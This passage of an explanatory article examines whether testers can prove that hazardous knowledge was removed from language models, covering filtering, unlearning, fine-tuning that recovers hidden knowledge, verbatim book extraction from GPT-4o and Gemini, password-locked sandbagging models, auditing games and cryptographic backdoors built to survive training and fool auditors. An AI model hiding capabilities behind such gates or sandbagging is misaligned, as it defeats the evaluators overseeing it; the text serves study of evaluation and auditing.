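The filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy, which was small to begin with. If a model recalls some answers and guesses the rest at random, the unfiltered model could recall about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%. The result is evidence that filtering works, but most of the above-chance accuracy remained.

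An outsider with access only to the filtered model would measure about 30.8% and could correctly report that it had some of the knowledge. This would not contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic reported a reduction. Testing that reduction would also require the matching unfiltered model, and the reduction would still be hard to detect. If a tester asked both models each of WMDP's 1,681 biology and chemistry questions once and treated the answers as independent, the difference would have a margin of error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Comparing the models question by question could narrow the margin.

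A fine-tuning test would face the same problem. Practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both of O'Brien and colleagues' models by about 2 points. If it raised the score of Anthropic's filtered model by as much, a tester without the twin could conclude that two-thirds of the missing knowledge had come back when none had. Chen and colleagues left the effect of fine-tuning to future work, so there is no relearning curve for these models.

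Chen and colleagues' experiment also gives a reason not to judge a filter by its classifier's accuracy. They added a second check by a larger model, which had done best of all their classifiers on artificial test documents. The two-step filter raised the WMDP score slightly instead of lowering it. They suggest that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

### Eighty dollars to teach what the filter left out

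*Protein language models* learn from amino acid sequences, written as strings of letters, instead of from words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the training entries. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others, and the drop in viral prediction was greater in larger models.

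The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral families they had left out, until each model matched an unfiltered one of the same size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. They also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text.

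These low prices are consistent with the filters having removed the material. The protein models were fine-tuned on the same families that the filter had left out, so $80 of training could teach them everything they had missed. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the filter "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Durability matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, but a claim that the weights lack certain information can be true even if the model can learn it quickly.

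Training on unrelated material can also improve a filtered model's predictions about the excluded subject. In another experiment, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the strictly filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect *non-viral* proteins. The correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score.

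This model had trained on neither viral proteins nor their close relatives, so it had presumably just become better at the task. In an unlearned model, the same improvement would look like suppressed knowledge coming back. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so its lead shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by about a fifth. Without the unfiltered model's curve, a tester would have overstated the recovery threefold.

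Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparisons across sizes. Their estimate of the amount of training the largest model needed spans a twofold range because they seldom measured its progress.

### An unlearned model that stays close to the reference

Some unlearning methods do better when researchers plot their curves beside the reference curve. Standard methods scale the change to each weight separately, while the method in *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts all the weights in a matrix together. The researchers made models unlearn a tenth of TOFU, then fine-tuned them on a random tenth of the unlearned material. They measured how long an opening the models needed to complete an answer from memory.

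The reference model, trained without the unlearned authors, remained poor at completing answers throughout retraining. A model unlearned with NPO and the new updates stayed close to it, while this ability rebounded much more sharply with RMU and standard updates. Because the NPO model resembled the reference model even during retraining, Choi and colleagues have better evidence of removal than a low score after unlearning would provide.

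The result may not hold for hazardous knowledge, since facts learned through fine-tuning, like those in TOFU, may be easier to remove. When Choi and colleagues applied NPO with the same kind of updates to WMDP biology, the score fell only from 63.9% to 40.9%. The model kept about 41% of its above-chance accuracy, even before any attempt to recover the rest.

### The comparison model that outsiders don't have

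No developer of a closed model appears to have given outside testers a matching model trained without the hazardous material. Anthropic's filtering experiment shows that a developer can train both models, at least at a moderate size, but Anthropic published only the scores.

The nearest thing to an exception is a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the testers several variants of the same trained model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. Comparing these variants can show how much knowledge the safeguards hide, but not how a model that never learned the biology would respond to the same training, because all the variants learned from the same material.

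Outsiders can't easily build a matching model. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' statements about filtering and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Training a matching model would also be expensive. A single training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 H100 hours, or roughly $62,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, and leading closed models are far larger.

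An outsider could use an open model as a stand-in. The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, in both filtered and unfiltered versions, so a tester can fine-tune them on the same text as a closed model. But they are small and, by design, not competitive with the best models of their size. If the closed model learns brelzine's melting point in five steps and the stand-in needs forty, the fact may already have been in the closed model, or the closed model may learn faster.

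There is also no settled way to correct for model size. In the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, larger filtered models needed more fine-tuning to catch up with their unfiltered counterparts, even as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models grew. The results may be compatible, since Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of original training, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. A tester extrapolating from a small open model to a large closed one would still have to choose which result to apply.

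The closed model can partly serve as its own reference. A tester could write data sheets for dyes with made-up names, mix them with the sheet for brelzine, and fine-tune the model on all of them. If the model learned brelzine's catalogue number much sooner than the others, it probably had some knowledge of brelzine before the fine-tuning.

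## What has hosted fine-tuning brought out of closed models?

Researchers have used hosted fine-tuning to make two leading closed models write out long passages of novels. Novels suit this test because a long passage has only one exact wording, so a tester can rule out guessing without a reference model. If a model that had never read a novel could guess each next word correctly 90% of the time, which is far too generous, it would get five words in a row right 59% of the time, but 460 in a row only about once in 10²¹ tries. The experiments bear on hazardous knowledge only indirectly, because no developer had claimed to remove these novels.

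### From plot summaries to the original text

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own services, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, on a commercial training platform. They then tested all three on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

The training task resembles one a writing-software company might want. Liu and colleagues cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at about half its length. They then trained the models to turn a summary, an author's name and a word count back into the original excerpt. To test the models, they summarised books left out of the training and collected 100 answers to each summary.

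They scored the answers by *coverage*. A word in the book counts as covered if it falls within a run of at least five consecutive words that also appears in one of the answers. Runs that merely repeat a phrase from the summary don't count. Coverage is the number of covered words divided by the number of words in the book.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the plots in its own words, with average coverage of 7.4% and no matching run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, and the longest matching runs exceeded 460 words.

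The 85–90% coverage combines matches from about 30,000 answers per book, most of them short, so it does not mean that a model typed out a book from beginning to end. When the training and test books had different authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 2.7% of a typical book. A few famous books were far above that average. With GPT-4o, runs of 50 or more words covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*.

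Short runs of words also match by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with answers that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, average coverage was 11.1%. The 7.4% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that it had memorised anything. Even 11.1% may be too low a baseline, because two texts about the same characters and events will share more phrases than two unrelated ones. A novel published after the models' training ended would give a better baseline, because the models would be given an accurate summary of a book that could not have been in their training data.

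These results for GPT-4o show that the longest run is often more informative than coverage. In each case, Liu and colleagues had trained the model on other books by the same author.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go* | 8.4% | 60.8% | 12 words | 225 words |
| *Conversations with Friends* | 12.4% | 45.1% | 13 words | 21 words |
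| *Americanah* | 5.1% | 38.5% | 18 words | 212 words |
| *On Chesil Beach* | 4.5% | 19.6% | 13 words | 33 words |

*Conversations with Friends* has higher coverage than *Americanah*, but its longest run is 21 words, compared with 212 for *Americanah*. A model that had learned Sally Rooney's style from her other books might produce many five-word matches without having memorized this one, but knowing an author's style could not explain a 212-word run.

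### Training on Murakami, testing on everyone else

To separate memory from style, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on books by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. This is a large-scale version of the design with held-out facts, because Murakami's books do not contain the text of *Twilight*. The average coverage of 48.5% and the long runs from *Coraline* come from this experiment. Five other randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results.

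The average was lower, at 35.2%, when the training and test books had the same author. The two experiments used different test books, and the second list contains many bestsellers, so the difference doesn't mean that Murakami works better as training text. Coverage was higher for more popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of ratings on the book site Goodreads.

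The researchers also varied the training text while testing on a single book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on SimpleStories, a collection of model-written stories, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues call this "near-zero extraction" in their conference abstract, which describes the long runs more accurately than the coverage.

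Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' original training data. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in that data and the synthetic stories were not, so only Woolf's text would restore a model's access to what it had stored. That may be right, but the two kinds of text also differ in style. SimpleStories is written in plain language, and a model fine-tuned on it may be less likely to write like Atwood. Testing on one book can't distinguish between these explanations.

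Either way, the synthetic stories make a good control. Fine-tuning on them did not bring out the novel's text, so further training alone does not explain the long passages. A tester who had fine-tuned these models only on SimpleStories might have concluded that they had not memorised *The Handmaid's Tale*. Someone testing for hazardous knowledge could make the same mistake, because they have good reason to prefer invented, harmless training text.

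The summaries might also have given the text away. On average, they contained about a fifth of an excerpt's content words and 57% of its names. But excerpts with fuller summaries did not produce noticeably longer matches. All the correlations Liu and colleagues calculated between summary fullness and match length were within 0.09 of zero.

The models often recited the wrong passage. Of the runs of more than 20 words in GPT-4o's output that matched the book, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. A tester who asks about one supposedly missing fact should therefore check the answer against the whole list of such facts, because the model may supply a different one.

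Liu and colleagues could observe the suppression directly in Llama-3.1-405B, an open model, because Meta published its weights from both before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Coverage reached 92.0% in the earlier version, with runs of up to 2,680 words. It was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the assistant, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Assistant training had hidden most of the text without removing it. GPT-4o and Gemini showed the same outward behavior, but their developers have not published the earlier versions needed to confirm that the cause was the same.

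In an earlier case, described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar products with two methods, one of which used fine-tuning. The fine-tuning undid the assistant training, so the model went back to simply continuing text. According to Liu and colleagues, the passages it then produced were short, from 50 tokens upwards, and some of the prompts included the opening words of the text being recovered. The total combines examples from both methods, so it doesn't show how many came from fine-tuning alone.

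### What developers have told officials and courts

In comments from 2023 that Liu and colleagues quote, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies" of what they learn from. Google told the same office that no copy of the training data is "present in the model itself". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Copyright Plaintiffs Demo AI Technology for NY Judge* (2025) reports that in June 2025, the year after it released GPT-4o, OpenAI also told a federal judge that its models don't store data but internalise statistical relationships.

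These statements are true only in the sense that nobody could find the text of a novel by reading through the weights. The experiments on GPT-4o and Gemini show that the weights hold the information needed to write out long passages of it, because neither the fine-tuning examples nor the prompts contained those passages.

In the same New York case, OpenAI has also relied on figures about ordinary use. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) quotes its September motion, in which the company says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversations, or seven in ten million, reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books. The reproduced text was typically a few dozen words long. PPC Land reports that OpenAI also counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs.

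These figures are compatible with the fine-tuning results because they depend on what users ask for and how well refusals and filters work, as well as on what the weights hold. Few people ask ChatGPT to recite a novel, and the model normally declines. Conversation logs are therefore weak evidence about what fine-tuning could bring out, though they are good evidence about how often the product gives users such text.

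Lawyers disagree about whether a model that can recite a book contains a copy of it. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two contrasting European rulings. A court in Munich found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the pictures it was trained on. American courts have not yet decided the question. In the New York case, the two sides had finished their written arguments by late November 2026 and were waiting for a hearing, according to *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) by the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs.

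Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where someone can extract the work without much difficulty. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in several of these cases, told The Atlantic (*AI's Memorization Crisis*, 2026) that a model might instead hold instructions for making a copy on request. This distinction could matter a great deal in copyright law, but it makes little difference to a removal claim. If a model can produce brelzine's catalogue number from instructions it holds, the information is in its weights, however hard it is to extract.

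### From novels to hazardous knowledge

OpenAI says it filtered GPT-4o's training data for weapons-related material. The book experiment shows that a paying customer could extract text that GPT-4o held but would not normally produce. It doesn't show whether the filter worked, because the filter did not target novels.

Facts are harder to test for than novels because they have no fixed wording. A model can give brelzine's melting point, 84 °C, without reproducing any sentence from the pages about it, so a test that looks for matching runs of words would miss it. A model may also derive the melting point from information about similar dyes, which it could not do for the text of page 40 of *Americanah*.

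Asking for arbitrary details restores much of the certainty that a model which answers correctly has seen the answer before. If brelzine has an eight-digit catalogue number and every number is equally likely, a model that never saw it has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it. But a correct catalogue number is poor evidence that the model could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure, because that depends on understanding the method.

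Famous novels are also unusually easy to memorise because they are so widely copied and quoted. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured 200 books in a range of open models and found that the amount memorised varied enormously between books and between models. A specialised technical fact may appear in only a handful of documents. In Hu and colleagues' test with pairs of names, fine-tuning brought back a frequent pair but not a rare one. If fine-tuning brings out *Coraline* but not an obscure fact about brelzine, the model may simply have memorised the fact less strongly.

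Repetition can also defeat a filter that works on whole documents. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest runs of text the models had recited. An exact search found only about 10% of the runs longer than 150 words, but a search that ignored capitalization and punctuation found about 87%. Deleting a novel's file from the training data would therefore leave many of its passages in place on other pages. Deleting the main brelzine data sheet would likewise leave any passages that other pages quoted.

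The most important difference is that ordinary assistant training and filters kept the models from reciting books, and nobody had tried to make the models unlearn them. Unlearning might hide information more thoroughly or remove it. The evidence that fine-tuning can undo unlearning comes from open models, such as those tested by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki and colleagues. Together with the book results, this evidence makes it plausible that fine-tuning through a hosted service could expose a failed attempt at unlearning in a closed model, but the book results alone don't establish this.

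### What the host decides during a job

In the experiments on open models, researchers controlled every step of training. With a hosted service, the host makes many of the decisions, and several of these could make a model appear to lack knowledge it still has.

The host may screen the examples. It is unlikely to reject a novelist's prose, but it may reject a whole job made up of questions about weapons. A rejection is not evidence for or against the claim that the knowledge was removed. A worse outcome for the tester is that the host drops the suspicious examples and trains on the rest without reporting it. Suppose a tester uploads the catalogue numbers of 628 dyes, the host discards 600, and the model then fails to give the numbers of the 157 held-out dyes. The tester would think that training on 628 examples had failed to recover the knowledge, when the host had used only 28.

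A tester can detect whether the host discarded training examples by adding a different made-up batch number to each example, then asking the finished model for every number. If the model has learned 28 batch numbers and none of the other 600, the host probably discarded the 600 examples that contained them. If it has learned none, the training was probably too weak to teach it anything.

The training settings matter just as much. The default settings for GPT-4o and Gemini were enough for Liu and colleagues to bring out the books, but defaults may not be enough against a method designed to resist fine-tuning. RepNoise, for example, failed only after Deeb and Roger had tried enough learning rates, and a host might not let customers choose the learning rate. A limit on the amount of training could be just as misleading. Xu and colleagues' damaged Yi-6B model recovered almost none of its accuracy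 after training on a small amount of unrelated text, but most of it after training on ten times as much, so a customer whose host allowed only the smaller amount would have missed this recovery.

A host also chooses which weights to change. Many fine-tuning services and researchers save computing power with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a square table of weights W with *d* rows and *d* columns, the altered model uses

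W′ = W + BA

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r* is much smaller than *d*. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 32, the training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many.

Training a small set of added weights can be enough to uncover memorised text. Liu and colleagues used LoRA with *r* = 32 on DeepSeek, and its coverage of *Americanah* was 36.9%, close to GPT-4o's 38.5%, though its longest run was only 62 words. But adding weights in the wrong place may achieve little. Hu and colleagues could restore most of an RMU-treated model's written answers only after setting the weights of the damaged layer to zero. If a host trained only other layers, that damage might remain and the model might keep producing nonsense. The customer couldn't tell which layers had changed unless the host disclosed it.

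A host could also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. The model would then be trained both to refuse questions about brelzine and to give catalogue numbers, and the two kinds of training might cancel out. Or the host could test the finished model and decline to serve it if it failed.

Finally, the host can put filters around the fine-tuned model, as Google's service did in the book experiment. Gemini often returned an empty answer, along with a code for "recitation", the title of a book and the position of the matching text. Liu and colleagues note that these blocks lowered some of Gemini's scores, since an empty answer contains no matching words.

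These blocks were themselves evidence that the model had memorized text from the books, since a filter that reports a match with *The Kite Runner* has presumably found words from the novel in the model's draft. A block from a filter for hazardous subjects is weaker evidence. Such a filter may block any answer about brelzine's melting point, so the tester couldn't tell whether the draft contained 84 °C or a wild guess.

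A tester can adapt the book experiment to check whether a hosted job could have found anything. Before testing a removal claim, the tester can fine-tune the model on one author's work, using the service and settings planned for the test, and see whether it starts to recite a famous book by another author. If it does, the training is strong enough to uncover at least one kind of suppressed text, and a later failure to find brelzine's catalogue number is somewhat stronger evidence that the number was removed. If it doesn't, and the host's filters are not blocking the recitation, the tester has no reason to expect the same job to uncover anything about brelzine. The check can't rule out measures aimed only at hazardous subjects, because a host that allows training on novels may still discard the examples about dyes.

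## Why can outsiders not prove that knowledge is gone?

Failing to extract knowledge from a model doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, however many prompts a tester tries. This is because a developer could build a model that holds brelzine's catalogue number but answers every question as a model without it would, unless the prompt contains a secret.

### Two models with the same answers

Model A never trained on any text about brelzine. Model B holds the catalogue number behind a gate, a part of the model that checks each prompt for a secret string K of 20 random letters and digits. Asked for the number,

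B(x) = A(x) if the prompt x does not contain K
B(x) = the catalogue number if x contains K

On every other subject the two models are the same.

Suppose a tester sends one of these models any number of questions, none of which contains K. Whatever answers come back, A and B were equally likely to give them:

Pr[answers | model A] / Pr[answers | model B] = 1

The ratio stays at 1 even if the tester asks in Japanese, adds worked examples, reads the token probabilities or chooses each question based on earlier answers. The tester is also very unlikely to guess K, because 62 possible characters in each place give about 7 × 10³⁵ strings. A tester who had tried a billion strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have had less than one chance in a billion of finding it.

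A removal claim covers every possible prompt, including those that nobody has thought of. Outsiders can refute it with one prompt that elicits an unguessable fact, but they cannot prove it by testing, because some prompts will always remain untried.

A model can retain knowledge that only certain prompts recover, even if nobody designed it that way. In the OrthoGrad model, calculated prompts recovered biology knowledge after jailbreaks had failed. The developer may also sincerely but wrongly believe that the knowledge is gone. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes models that pass the standard checks for unlearning and then produce the supposedly forgotten material when a prompt contains an attacker's hidden trigger.

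Hosted fine-tuning lets the tester change B's weights, which may break the gate. But the host runs the job and returns only the retrained copy's answers, so the tester still can't tell the two models apart if the retrained B answers like a retrained A whenever K is absent. A dishonest host could guarantee matching answers by secretly running every customer's job on A. If the host is honest, the outcome depends on whether ordinary training opens the gate, which researchers have measured on open models.

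### Opening a gate by training

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built working versions of model B. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They did this with models of about 7 billion weights on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU questions. Then, without using the password, they fine-tuned the models on good answers to some problems and tested them on others.

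On the three tasks with long answers, a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 weren't much better than four. Explanations of code errors also improved quickly, but never reached the level that the password unlocked. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a long one and is easier to memorise. MMLU is the closest of these tasks to a test of facts, so someone looking for hidden facts should plan on hundreds of examples.

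The quality of the examples also mattered. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed that model but often stayed far below their own performance with the password. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but training on subjects that had not been locked had little effect.

These locks were fairly superficial because the researchers had added them to finished models. In a toy task with models of 18 million weights, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to open, though all of them eventually opened. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to build a lock that resists fine-tuning, and they point out that a developer who wanted to deceive auditors might try.

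Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by setting up a contest between two teams. (*Sandbagging* means hiding what a model can do.) One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and the other tried to find the locked ones. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and examining their activations, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. It had missed one locked model and labeled all three harmless models as locked. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

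The training worked better than that score suggests. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task fully unlocked both locked models, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a rise in score was poor evidence of a lock. Fine-tuning on other tasks did not unlock the models, and neither did training them not to refuse.

A relearning test that trains on unrelated text rules out new learning. Such training had largely undone RMU, but it did not remove the password locks. A test that trains on some of the missing facts and asks for others has a better chance of opening a lock, because it stays within the locked subject. However, its training examples are the ones a host is most likely to reject.

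Researchers have since built test models whose hidden capabilities are harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses models that combine a password lock with circuit breaking, so that both their activations and their answers differ when the password is missing. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), changing the activations of eleven password-locked models worked as well as fine-tuning them, but it recovered nothing from circuit-broken models.

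### How badly silence can mislead

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the two-model argument into theorems about how far a tester can misjudge a model. The theorems apply to any unsafe behaviour, and here that behaviour is giving a fact that the developer says is gone. They compare ε, the share of the tester's questions that open a gate, with δ, the larger share of users' questions that open it.

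The gap between ε and δ can arise without anyone intending it. In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers rarely test a self-driving car in snow, but its buyer drives in snow on nearly every trip. A tester could make the same mistake by asking about brelzine almost entirely in English when half the customers write in Japanese.

Suppose the tester draws *m* questions at random. If ε is small, probably none of them opens the gate, and the tester can't tell whether the risk in real use is zero or large. To state this formally, let L be the extra harm that a question does when it opens the gate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the risk, its average error on at least one of the two models is no less than

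(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^*m*

If ε = 0.1%, δ = 50% and L = 1, half of users' questions bring out the fact. After 300 test questions, the bound is 0.125 × 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.093. The true risk is either zero or 50%, and the tester's estimate will be off by at least nine percentage points on average for one of these models. The proof assumes that the questions are independent and that the two models answer identically whenever the gate stays shut.

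A tester might hope to do better by choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this needn't help if a random *hash function*, which scatters inputs without any visible pattern, determines which prompts open the gate. Each new question then has the same chance ε of opening it, however the tester chose the question. The chance that *m* questions open it at least once is no more than *m*ε, and the worst-case average error is at least

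(εL / 4) · (1 − *m*ε)

This bound is much less alarming than the one for random questions. With the same ε and 300 questions, it is under 0.02 percentage points, because a gate scattered at random opens as rarely for users as for testers.

Srivastava also calculates how many random questions it takes to find a gate. The average is 1/ε, or 1,000 questions when ε = 0.1%, and ln(1/η)/ε questions are enough to keep the chance of missing the gate below η. These formulas help only a tester who has some idea of ε, and for a 20-character password ε is practically zero.

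The most striking theorem describes a gate that opens every time in real use and practically never in testing. It relies on a *trapdoor one-way function* f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. The gate opens on a pair of strings (x, π) if f(π) = x. Someone with the trapdoor can take any x and calculate a π that fits, so δ = 1. For a tester without the trapdoor, limited to a feasible amount of computing,

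Pr[the tester tells the models apart] ≤ 1/2 + negl(λ)

Here λ sets the strength of the secret, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. The tester does hardly better than a coin toss.

Like much of cryptography, the theorem assumes that such functions exist. It also assumes that the tester cannot compute f, since anyone who can compute it can open the gate by choosing any π and working out f(π). Because f must stay secret anyway, a long random password would protect the gate about as well against a tester who never sees a working prompt.

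These limits apply to testers who see only the model's answers. Srivastava shows that testers who can inspect the model's internals can avoid these limits, provided the inspection is better than chance at recognising an open gate. The theorems are worst-case results about models built to defeat the tester, and Srivastava notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such gates. The theorems show that a model's failure to reveal hazardous knowledge does not prove the knowledge is gone, but they do not estimate how often a model that reveals nothing still has it.

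### A gate made from digital signatures

Anyone who sees a password once can use it again. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a gate without this weakness. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate program, then sells applicants a tiny change to their forms that guarantees approval.

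The gate uses a *digital signature*, which computers also use to check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs the update with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. In the gated model, one part of the input serves as a message and another as its signature, and a valid signature opens the gate. Seeing valid signatures on some messages doesn't help anyone forge one for a new message, so a tester who obtained a working prompt about brelzine could not adapt it to ask about another dye.

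Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add such a gate to any model so that no efficient method can find even one input on which the gated and original models differ. This holds even if the tester knows exactly how the gate checks a signature, which makes the result stronger than Srivastava's in that respect. The paper deals with programs that sort inputs into two classes, but the gate runs alongside the original model, so in principle a trainer could attach one to a language model.

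They extend the argument to further training. The usual training method, *gradient descent*, changes each weight according to how much a tiny change in it would alter the model's error. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one more layer and a similar size, so that altering any single weight has no effect on the output. For the weights **w** of the rebuilt network and any measure of error ℓ,

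∇ℓ(**w**) = 0

so gradient descent leaves the network exactly as it was.

If the whole model were rebuilt this way, a tester would soon notice, because it couldn't learn anything, not even the made-up batch numbers that reveal whether a host used the training examples. But a builder would need to protect only the gate and what lies behind it. The rest of the model could then learn from a customer's examples as usual, and the training job would appear to succeed. Goldwasser and colleagues add that most natural versions of the signature gate already survive gradient descent.

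A gate of this strength takes deliberate engineering. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies gates that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, as most gates in the research literature on language models do. During training, the model has to learn from these examples which prompts open the gate. Anyone with the weights and as many labelled examples could learn the same rule, so the gate can't be cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

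Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the prompt, success at installing the gate and at reconstructing it rose together, but when the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. Gates that arise by accident or through tampered training labels are therefore probably easier to reconstruct than the signature gate. This helps customers of a closed model little, because they have neither the weights nor a prompt that opens the gate.

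### What silence is worth

Outside tests still provide evidence, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Bayes' rule updates the odds that the knowledge is gone:

odds after the test = odds before × Pr[silence | removed] / Pr[silence | suppressed]

Suppose a tester considers removal and suppression equally likely at the start. A model passes a test if it shows no sign of the knowledge, and the tester assumes that a model without the knowledge always passes. The first test samples the model's answers, and a suppressed model would pass it 60% of the time. If the model passes, the odds of removal become 1/0.6, or about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 62.5%. The second is a relearning test, which only 10% of the suppressed models that passed the first test would also pass. If the model passes again, the odds rise tenfold to about 16.7 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

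The 60% and 10% are invented, but they reflect a real difference, since fine-tuning has often brought back knowledge that questioning the model did not. The 10% has to apply to models that have already passed the sampling test. If the two tests tend to miss the same models, the true value is higher than 10% and the final probability is lower.

A gate designed to pass both tests will pass them every time, and so will a model without the knowledge. Both likelihood ratios are therefore 1, so a tester who starts with even odds between removal and such a gate still has even odds after both tests.

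A tester has to consider all of these possibilities together. Suppose the tester gives removal a 50% chance, ordinary suppression 45% and a designed gate 5%.

| Possibility | Before testing | After a silent sampling test | After a silent relearning test too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 50% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary suppression | 45% | 32.9% | 4.7% |
| Designed gate | 5% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The tests nearly rule out ordinary suppression, but removal is still ten times as likely as a designed gate, as it was at the start. Even if the tests ruled out ordinary suppression completely, the probability of removal could not rise above 50/55, or about 91%. Raising it further would require a different kind of evidence, such as the developer's training records.

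A single success moves the odds far more. Suppose the tester sends 300 prompts and one produces brelzine's eight-digit catalogue number. A model without the number has at most about three chances in a million of guessing it in 300 tries, while a suppressed model would produce it in 40% of such tests under the assumptions above. If suppression and removal were equally likely before the test, suppression is now about 133,000 times as likely as removal.

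### Is it enough that the model does not answer?

If no outsider can tell model A from model B, the difference between them may seem unimportant in practice. Yoon and colleagues discuss this view in their position paper on the word "unlearning", under the heading "Isn't It Enough to Not Answer?" Its supporters argue that the main risk in many products is exposure, so it is enough for a system to reliably withhold private data, copyrighted passages and unsafe instructions from users. Many existing benchmarks measure whether a system withholds such material.

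Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding answers is often enough when the only aim is to control a product's output. But they object that tests of withholding cover a limited set of prompts, and that the same information may come out under attack or after further training. What a model learned may also survive as a broader ability. They imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. If the developer only blocked those solutions, the model would keep the improvement in mathematics it gained from them. Similarly, a model that refuses to discuss brelzine might still use what it learned from the brelzine pages when advising on other dyes.

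The two-model argument gives supporters of non-disclosure a better case than they might expect. An attacker without the secret gets no more out of B than out of A, so B protects the public as well as A does as long as the secret and the weights stay safe.

However, few suppressed models are likely to be as secure as B. A tester has a few weeks to ask a few thousand questions, while the public has years and may ask billions. Someone may steal the weights or leak the secret, and the developer may later relax a filter or start selling fine-tuning. Withholding answers can be enough to justify offering a closed product if the developer keeps watching for failures, but it can't justify publishing the weights on the grounds that the knowledge is gone.

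### The same weights from different data

Some removal claims would remain uncertain even if the developer shared the weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that whether a model has unlearned some data depends on the procedure that produced the model and cannot be determined from its final weights.

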